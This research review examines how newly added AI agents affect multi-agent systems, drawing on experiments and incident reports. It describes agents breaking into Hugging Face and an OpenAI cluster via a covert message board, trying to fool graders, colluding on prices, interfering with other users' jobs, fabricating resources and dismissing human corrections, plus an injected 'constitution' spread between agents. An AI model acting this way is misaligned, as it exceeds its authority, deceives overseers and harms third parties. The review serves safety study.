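In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with automatic requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. A single run doesn't show how common this failure is. One agent that repeatedly sends requests does little harm, but copies of the same model tend to adopt the same tactic at the same time.

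Agents may also compete because they act for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured what a group loses when each user has a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models, usually with 20 episodes per scenario. In each setting they compared a coordinator, one agent that serves everyone, with a team of one agent per user. Only some teams could exchange messages.

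In the compute setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models, and the budget was too small for all their jobs. In the release setting, four programmers wanted their fixes included before a deadline, but they had time to test only some of them. In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a day that was already full, so each booking meant moving a routine patient. The table gives results for teams that could exchange messages. The compute and release scores are percentages of the best achievable value, and the clinic score is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

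| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal, booking or trip. One user made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

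The compute teams did badly partly because many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted dropped from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so team size may not be the only cause of the drop.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. An operator who judged a newcomer by the group's total output could therefore reward it for taking resources from the incumbents' users.

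The personal assistants failed at a handoff. In 94–99% of episodes, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but the message had entered the text that agent was working from before it placed the order in only 47–67%. A log of sent messages would not have revealed this problem. The order honoured the request 56–68% of the time when the message had entered that text beforehand, compared with 19–36% when it had not.

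#### What a team lead can fix

Paliskara and colleagues added a lead to the compute teams, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directed or advised the others. Every version of the lead improved the result at every team size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 outperformed the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not. Adding an agent can therefore improve a system, at least when the agent takes on a responsibility that no other agent has. However, these leads were there from the start, so they did not have to change the habits of an established team.

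A lead made almost no difference to the shared bookings. When the researchers reran failed episodes, 47.4% of Opus 5's succeeded if only a lead could place the order, compared with 45.5% if nothing was changed. With a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's result, when agents were told not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call.

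The travel company could appoint a lead over its own four agents but not over a hotel's agent, and a coordinator serving both sides would have to know each side's price limits. In a system that spans organisations, a check built into the shared platform may be easier to agree on.

### Collusion without a private channel

Competing agents can also cooperate against everyone else. Anthropic tested this with a *Bertrand game*, a standard model of price competition in which sellers offer the same product and customers prefer the cheapest. If all sellers pay the same wholesale price, each has a reason to undercut the others until prices are close to wholesale. In Anthropic's version, three to eight agents all paid a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

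When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every means of direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public list. An operator monitoring messages between agents would not detect this second form of collusion, because there would be no messages.

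Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that sellers could drift into keeping prices high without a channel for coordinating. Instructions not to collude were often insufficient when collusion was profitable and nothing in the environment enforced the rule. Shared written principles worked well in Cat and Dog, where both players wanted the same result, but a seller told not to collude has to give up profit that its task rewards.

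All the sellers in these games started together, so the results don't show whether a newcomer would break up collusion or join it. A new pricing agent could easily join by copying the going rate, though, without any agreement with the other sellers and perhaps without detecting that the rate is collusive.

Training an agent to resist exploitation can make it treat others worse. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and other training specific to business tasks. It left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

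### When to believe a lone voice

An agent has to decide not only whether to cooperate but also whom to believe. Anthropic tested the choice of whom to believe in two experiments, which call for opposite reactions to a source that disagrees with the others.

In the first, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

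The other experiment used a *hidden profile*, a puzzle from research on human groups. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual members. For the group to succeed, a member had to speak up and the others had to take what it said seriously. In 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups reached a majority for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Four members who each tossed a coin would produce a majority for the right option 31% of the time.

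An agent can't solve both problems by becoming more or less trusting in general. Suppose one source contradicts the others, and the agent believes it with probability *t*. If lone sources are right in a share *q* of such cases, the agent reaches the right answer with probability

*qt* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)

When *q* is one half, the agent is right half the time whatever the value of *t*, because each time it believes one more honest expert, it also believes one more liar. When *q* is 0.8, the agent does best by believing every lone source, but it is still wrong in the 20% of cases where the source is lying or mistaken. To do better, it has to distinguish between sources by checking their evidence or past accuracy.

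Making models less suggestible can similarly make them less open to valid corrections. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open models, which first answered a question alone and then learned that several peers all disagreed. When the peers were wrong, the models gave up a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions that asked them to recall a fact without options. Across six methods for reducing this, the better a model held on to its correct answers, the less readily it accepted a valid correction, with an exception for one method under a particular condition.

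A new agent makes this problem harder because it has no track record. It may be the only agent that knows a hotel's terms have changed, or the only one that has misread them. The existing agents can't use its past results to judge which is more likely, so they might rely on its title instead. Huang and colleagues found that once an agent appeared to have authority, others consistently dropped plans that met the required standards in favour of what it wanted. Calling a new agent "senior reviewer" could therefore lead others to accept its mistaken claims without enough evidence.

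### Errors that models share

Agents that never influence one another can still make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public test, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another test, with 349 models and ten options for most questions, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

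Shared errors make one agent less useful for checking another. If the travel company investigates only when two agents' answers differ, it would miss about 60 of every 100 questions that both get wrong, compared with about 33 if their errors were unrelated.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to share errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even if they came from different companies. When some models graded others, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

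Kim and colleagues' models are now old, but newer models still share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

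#### How discussion makes it worse

Conversation can remove what independence the agents had. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent agents a group is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

*N* is the number of agents, and ρ measures how closely their answers agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for complete agreement. When copies of a small Qwen model debated hard multiple-choice questions, ρ was about 0.85 regardless of *N*. At that level of agreement, three agents were worth 1.11 independent ones and thirty were worth 1.17, so a fourth copy would have added almost nothing.

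On mathematics problems with no answer options, the agents at first disagreed more. Thirty agents that revised their answers without seeing the others' produced answers about as varied as those of six independent agents, while thirty that debated produced only as much variety as about 1.8. This measure doesn't reflect how good the answers were. To find out why debate improved answers, Bertalanič and Fortuna also showed agents irrelevant answers to other questions. On the mathematics problems, seeing these helped about as much as letting an agent reconsider its own answer. Much of the benefit credited to debate may therefore come from agents reconsidering their answers.

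In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people gave an obviously wrong answer in about 32% of the trials in which everyone else in the room had already given it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which reports this figure, tests language models using the same design with seven simulated peers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every leading model it tested conformed, but mainly to answers close to its own. Hardly any accepted a distant answer, and ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. A new agent whose output is slightly wrong may therefore mislead the existing agents more than one whose output is absurd, and a series of small errors could lead them far from the correct answer.

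### A different model as the newcomer

If copies of a model share blind spots, the obvious remedy is to add an agent built on another company's model. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that only mixing model families raised the limit on how many independent answers a group could produce. Changing how the agents communicated did not help, though most of the models they tested were small. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) chose team members partly by how different their errors were, and these teams consistently beat teams chosen for individual quality alone.

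But a different model may be harder to work with. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed teams of three agents in a simulated survival world where they gathered materials, built things and fought. Some tasks required several agents to act in the same step, or one agent to finish within a time limit what another had started. The researchers formed six teams of mixed models and compared each team's performance with the average its three models achieved when each played with copies of itself.

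All six mixed teams coordinated worse than their same-model counterparts, by an average of 3.3 percentage points of the maximum score. This is a large loss because the scores were already low. For one combination of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models, same-model teams averaged 11.9%, while the mixed team scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after the three models changed roles. On tasks that did not require coordination, five of the six mixed teams did better than their same-model counterparts, and the average gain across all six was 1.1 points.

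Tessera and colleagues suggest that the models may have had different conventions or planned over different lengths of time. They treat the result as initial evidence because it covers only six teams in one environment. In a group guessing task, *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) similarly found that mixing models made behaviour more varied but did not improve the group's performance.

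Using similar models can help when agents need to make the same choice, but can cause conflicts when they need to make different ones. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. The names collided because the agents needed separate branches. The same result would have been a success if the task had been to agree on a name without talking.

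A different model might therefore be more useful as a checker than as a partner in a step that depends on close timing. A checker is useful because it disagrees, and it can object without sharing the existing agents' habits. Anderson, writing after real incidents of unsanctioned coordination, recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents they watch, preferably one from another family. Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models make similar mistakes even across companies, which limits how much this can achieve.

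### How a harmful idea spreads

Errors spread when agents accept what they read, but some beliefs and instructions also make the agents that adopt them recruit others. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Mind Viruses*. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. Five had normal instructions, while the sixth held a belief, was told to spread it and could only send messages. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers had another model rewrite the instructions over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the belief in its own memory file.

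The harmless beliefs spread more easily than the harmful ones. Belief in AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents, but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. Some Gemini agents that adopted the belief abandoned their coding work and discussed isolating agents that had not adopted it, although seriously harmful actions were rare. When the agent that introduced a belief could message only one other agent, the belief seldom spread further. A new agent that can message only a few others at first is therefore easier to contain than one that can message every agent.

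A second experiment linked agents in a chain of short conversations and erased their working memory between sessions, so an idea could survive only in files. Agents that had saved the idea in the file that loads with their instructions passed it on in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for those that had saved it elsewhere. An idea with probability *p* of being passed on tends to keep spreading when each carrier meets more than 1/*p* others, so at 55% it is enough for each carrier to meet two.

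Adding a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them, even after the researchers tried to evolve messages to get around the warning. Warned agents often persuaded agents carrying such an idea to delete it. Agents with blank instructions and no task were the most susceptible, and many new agents are in that state for their first minutes. An operator could give a new agent its task and the warning before connecting it to other agents.

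Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the danger real but currently limited. They failed to spread the same kind of messages through posts on a copy of a social network for agents, partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages. However, the conversations were short, and a language model wrote nearly all the ideas. Anderson points out that the defence may have succeeded easily partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate. Papadopoulos and colleagues also warn that once many agents carry an idea, an operator may have to reset most of them at once to stop the remaining carriers from bringing it back.

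### Teams that care less than their members

A group can also behave worse because of how it divides the work, even without any harmful message. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents running the same model on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting projects, such as raising a regional bank's profits, based on cases in which US regulators had penalised companies. The other two were software projects, a news recommender and a policy for treating possible sepsis. In each task, the business goal created an incentive to cause harm.

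With Claude Opus 4.1, the consulting organisations scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. The ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents refused more often, but about 78% of the difference remained after the researchers excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the organisations' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

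Transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split a project into narrow jobs, and the agents doing those jobs seldom considered whether the whole plan was acceptable. Agents also didn't reply to colleagues who raised ethical concerns, and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent proposed testing the news recommender with a method that rewarded misinformation. The agent that reviewed the proposal had written a more balanced method itself but approved the proposal anyway.

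Both failures matter when an operator adds a newcomer as a safeguard. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, newcomers learned an arbitrary rule from being met with silence. A safeguard agent could just as easily learn to stop objecting in the same way, or the silence could cut it off from information it needs. A reviewer that can't block a plan may only make it look safer than it is.

The gap varied by model and by task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. When Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4.1, the organisations' ethics penalty shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, both the single agents and the organisations became more careful, but the penalty stayed at 0.142.

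## Observations of running systems and reports of incidents

Deployed agents keep memories for months, work on live websites and deal with people who want different things from them. Records of these systems therefore show what happens when a new agent joins under conditions that laboratory experiments leave out. But they almost never include a comparison group, because nobody ran the same system over the same weeks without the new agent. The people who publish these records also choose which episodes to report, and unusual ones are more interesting to read about.

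### Arrivals in the AI Village

The longest public record comes from the AI Village, a group of agents that the research initiative AI Digest has run every weekday since 1 April 2025, according to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a memory file, and all share a group chat. The organisers set a new open-ended goal every few weeks, such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise, and add leading models as companies release them. Kozobarich, an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours.

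One well-documented case is the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Four agents were preparing a public event in San Francisco with the help of a human organiser. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, Fable 5 went through the event materials on its first afternoon, playing a shy guest who wouldn't ask for help. It found an activity where such a guest would get stuck, a schedule with out-of-date times and a broken web page. The group fixed all three the same day. Fable 5 also built two of the web tools for the event.

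Four days after Claude Fable 5 joined, and hours before the event opened, the organisers announced that it could not take part because Anthropic had suspended access to the model in response to a US export control directive. The other agents ran the event with the tools it had written, so within days the group had come to depend on software whose author was no longer available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote this account, which carries a warning that it may contain errors. An existing agent or a person who looked at the materials afresh might also have found the same faults.

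Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made a less useful start when it joined the Village in the last days of a 2026 fundraiser. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) jokes that it achieved little except picking up the group's bad habits of flooding message boards for agents with posts and then waiting. Nobody can tell whether Kimi copied the other agents or would have behaved that way anywhere, but the newcomers that Wynn and colleagues studied did copy habits that served no purpose.

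The fundraiser also shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The agents raised $510 in 2026, compared with about $2,000 a year earlier, although the models were much more capable. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to a loss of human interest. People could join the chat and help in 2025, but only agents could post there in 2026, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

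Other changes also overlap with the arrival of new agents. AI Digest's timeline shows that within about a month in autumn 2025, the organisers lengthened the working day, removed Grok 4, set a new goal and added GPT-5.1. For a later goal, AI Digest put three agents in a chat room called "best" and all the others in one called "rest". If the group's work improved or worsened after an arrival, any of these changes could be the cause.

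#### What the new models did to the rest

Newer models have done better than older ones at the AI Village's work. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky) reviews 19 models that pursued 16 goals between April and December of that year. OpenAI's o3 often dropped its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets, and it invented resources such as a phone or a budget, while GPT-5.2 had done neither. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 played 8 matches and made 8 exhibits.

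The chess and museum figures are more informative than the fundraising totals because both agents had the same goal at the same time. But they measure only the newcomer's output. The review doesn't report whether Sonnet did more or less once Opus had arrived, which an operator would also want to know.

It reports that one agent could hold back all the others. While the group was organising an event, o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts. The list did not exist, but every agent came to believe it did, and searching for it took more than eight hours. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and blamed faulty software, which led other agents to doubt their own computers. The organisers removed o3 after months of similar false reports. They have also let retired agents return with their memories intact, so a returning agent could bring back old errors.

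The chat helped in a contest to play as many computer games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher. When the organisers repeated the contest without the chat, agents stuck with whatever game they had opened first. This is one of the few Village results that include a comparison. In other trials, the organisers gave a Village goal to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group. These trials were few and informal, but they are evidence against assuming that adding an agent will increase output.

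### What a newcomer inherits

A newcomer to the Village can use the many handoff notes, essays and histories that the agents have written. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* page also lists a guide by the agents that covers onboarding, tools, governance and lessons learned. Kozobarich found that the agents wrote such guides but didn't point new agents to them, and later rediscovered lessons they had already written down. The agents can now search the Village's whole history, but most of it still goes unread. If the travel company writes a handbook for its booking agent, it should put the handbook in the agent's instructions rather than rely on the existing agents to mention it.

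The records that agents read can be wrong. After 40 actions, a Village agent decides what to save in its memory file, and condenses the file if it is too long. Condensing can turn "I think I checked the document" into "I checked the document", and the next session starts from the version without the doubt.

#### False memories that survive correction

In one episode, several agents imagined a document and spent a day searching for it. When people told them it did not exist, the agents took the correction as gaslighting. Their logs showed a long search, which they treated as evidence that the document had existed. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote a Village history in which the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". A newcomer that read this history would learn to doubt the organisers before dealing with them.

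Another false memory came from a game in which some agents secretly played saboteurs. An agent called Claude Code malfunctioned because of a technical fault, and the others voted it out. An administrator explained the fault the next day. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

Agents can also form a false memory from a real event. Agents in the Village had made a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents saved the reply as a sign of interest and decided to mention it in every later message. By the end of the project, they were telling people that the charity used the tool to check more than 100 million people.

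Kozobarich notes that the agents usually accept human corrections, so these episodes are exceptions. They resemble a result from De Marzo and colleagues, in which a group kept a position after the agents that introduced it were gone. In the Village, written records can have the same effect, because removing o3 does not delete any of its claims that other agents have saved in their files.

### Failures that needed a second agent

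For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited 20 AI researchers to try to break a group of running agents over two weeks. There were six main agents, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account and access to a chat server. Most could do almost anything on their machines, including rewriting their own instructions. The paper describes 16 cases. In ten of them something went wrong, and in the other six an attack failed or the agents cooperated well.

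Most of the failures required only one agent and one person. In one, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but handed over the full text of an email that contained it. An operator could find such weaknesses by testing a new agent alone. The other cases are more relevant here because they depended on a second agent.

#### The exchange that lasted nine days

The best-known case began when a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Nobody told them when to stop, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). The conversation itself cost little, since it used under 7,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of a long magazine article. It is more concerning that the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each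 other, and that Flux set up a scheduled task to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

The researchers planned this test after a false alarm. The agents' owner had seen the two answering each other, assumed they were in an endless loop and shut Flux down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. Even someone who watches a system closely can mistake human influence for the agents' own behavior.

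In a related test, the chat server labelled Flux's own posts with its user ID, and Flux mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began publishing its source code to compare with that of the supposed copy. Ash worked out what was wrong but didn't step in, and Flux recovered after about six minutes. A test of Flux without a shared channel would not have produced this confusion.

#### What agents passed to one another

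Agents passed on harmful instructions as readily as useful skills. An outsider persuaded one agent, Ash, to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The outsider could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in certain ways. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the link, unprompted, to another agent, Jarvis, which gave the outsider a way to reach Jarvis too. A newly added agent might receive a document like this from an existing agent on its first day and have no reason to distrust it.

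Two other agents, Doug and Mira, helped each other. At a researcher's request, Doug taught Mira how to download scientific papers. Doug's download command failed because the website blocked Mira's machine with a test meant to keep programs out, but another link that Doug suggested worked. Doug also explained how its own web browser was set up, since Mira's machine had no browser. On another occasion, a researcher asked both agents to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira agreed. After each had posted a summary of its day, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was following a pattern typical of manipulation, and Mira decided to refuse such requests in future.

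The same pair also rejected an email that falsely claimed an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but their reasoning was poor. They checked the claim by sending a question to the supposedly stolen account, and each took the other's agreement as further confirmation. Both agents ran on the same model, so their agreement was even weaker evidence.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and they don't estimate how often. They didn't document every unsuccessful attack, so readers can't calculate a rate from the reported cases. Researchers also prompted most of the agents' actions. The agents readily asked people for instructions and almost never used the features that let them act unprompted. Nobody added a new agent to an established group, so the exercise shows what agents can pass to one another but not how a new agent changes that.

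### Agents that formed a group of their own

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 in which agents that the company meant to keep apart formed a group. The agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model, never meant for release, drove most of the activity.

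OpenAI also let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examine records on its premises for six days. They published their findings as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A further detail, about an alert in June, comes from Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Together, the three accounts give this sequence:

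| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another during training and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the software store | On-call staff traced an alert to the message board and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages |
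| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed credentials and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI responded to an alert, linked the two break-ins and disclosed its role |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

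#### Newcomers to the message board

OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, when those already on the board had agreed on ways to reply to one another, share files, assign work and put a risky action on hold. One agent created a personal mailbox that nobody used, another reinvented the idea hours later, and others then copied it. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the first wave's method of signing messages to prove who had sent them.

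Some newcomers also changed the group. About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder gave it a full set of notes. Within days, the newcomer had adopted the group's aims and reorganised the group's work. It organised hundreds of agents and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that led back to it.

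The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers their tests required, but they believed that the grading software would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the software did not do this. The founder had adopted the false belief and passed it on, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a nonexistent check. As with the Village's imaginary document, each newcomer joined a group that was already convinced of something false.

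OpenAI also removed every message the agents had left when it replaced the software store in early July, but new agents were communicating again within a day of the restart. Having the same training and the same kind of tasks as the earlier agents was enough for them to start again without any record of the old messages.

#### Misled, or already misbehaving?

It is unclear whether the group misled its members or attracted agents that were already misbehaving. Most agents found the board while looking for a way to cheat, usually because their task was impossible. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Anderson argues that such agents may have been easy to influence because the group gave them a justification for what they were already doing.

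The agents' stated reasons support this. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 hoped to learn how the grading worked or to get access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

Other evidence suggests that the group did influence its members' behavior. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one of them found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. Some took their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group, sometimes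 under pressure from agents that had recruited them.

Agents could also restrain each other. One agent that had gained access to an email account asked on the board whether it should write to a dataset's owner. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea. A few agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and left. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

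The records can't show whether the board influenced agents to cheat, because they cover only agents that used it. If nearly all of those agents were set on cheating before they arrived, the board would be full of cheats even if it influenced no one. A fair test would compare them with agents that had equally impossible tasks but never found the board. Until someone runs that test, the most plausible reading is that most members arrived wanting to cheat, and the group supplied the means and the target.

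Another reason for caution about the details is that the three researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, which were too long for them to read. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

#### Training and missing safeguards

OpenAI traces the unauthorised messages to training in which agents work together on one task. It believes the agents carried this behaviour over to tasks they should have done alone. According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to others.

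In one exchange that fits this explanation well, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission and continued, although the second had no authority to give permission. An OpenAI researcher offered Wijk and colleagues a similar explanation, but testing it was outside the scope of their investigation. If the explanation is right, a new agent that readily takes orders from the agent above it may also take them from any other agent that can send it messages.

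The tests also lacked several protections that OpenAI's customers have. Anderson writes that OpenAI had disabled monitoring on purpose. OpenAI confirms that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these tests. It says the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made that estimate with hindsight, and staff had already let the tests continue after one alert in June. In a later experiment, adding the commercial product's instructions and software made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test.

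These conditions make the incident weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do the same. A company's booking agent, for example, seldom has an impossible task, a budget that lasts for days and thousands of copies working beside it. The incident is stronger evidence that agents can form a group without anyone adding them to one, and that giving agents separate tasks doesn't guarantee they will stay separate.

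The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported related behaviour in August 2026. According to Anderson, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories, and the model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

More incidents may become known only gradually. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), a September entry in a database of AI incidents, describes OpenAI agents that posted more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site, and says the company acknowledged failures of transparency. An AI system wrote the entry, so the figure needs better support. Companies can report only the incidents they notice, and outsiders learn mainly about those that companies disclose or that harm someone else.

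### A precedent in ordinary software

A newly added component can make a running system fail even when no learned agent is involved. This happened on 1 August 2012, when the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an update to its automated trading software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in a 2013 order.

Knight was adding code to the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of the system's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code gave a new meaning to a marker in each order that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, so the marker still switched it on in the eighth server.

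Power Peg should have stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much of an order had been filled, and it had not retested Power Peg afterward, so the eighth server kept trading without a limit. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

This is a very simple form of miscoordination, much like two agents reading 03/04 as different dates. The case is far easier to interpret than anything in the AI Village because Knight made one identifiable change, the trouble began when the market opened that morning, and investigators could read every line of the code. A language model's behavior can't be traced to a line of code in the same way, and the model may react differently to the same message on another day.

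Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to repair the system, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the old software, but incoming orders still carried the marker that activated the old function, so it began running on those servers too, and the losses grew.

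## Testing an agent before it joins

Testing Knight Capital's new code alone could not have revealed the old function left on the eighth server, but sending a realistic order through all eight servers before the market opened probably would have. An operator adding an AI agent has a similar but harder problem, because the agents already in the system may not react the same way twice.

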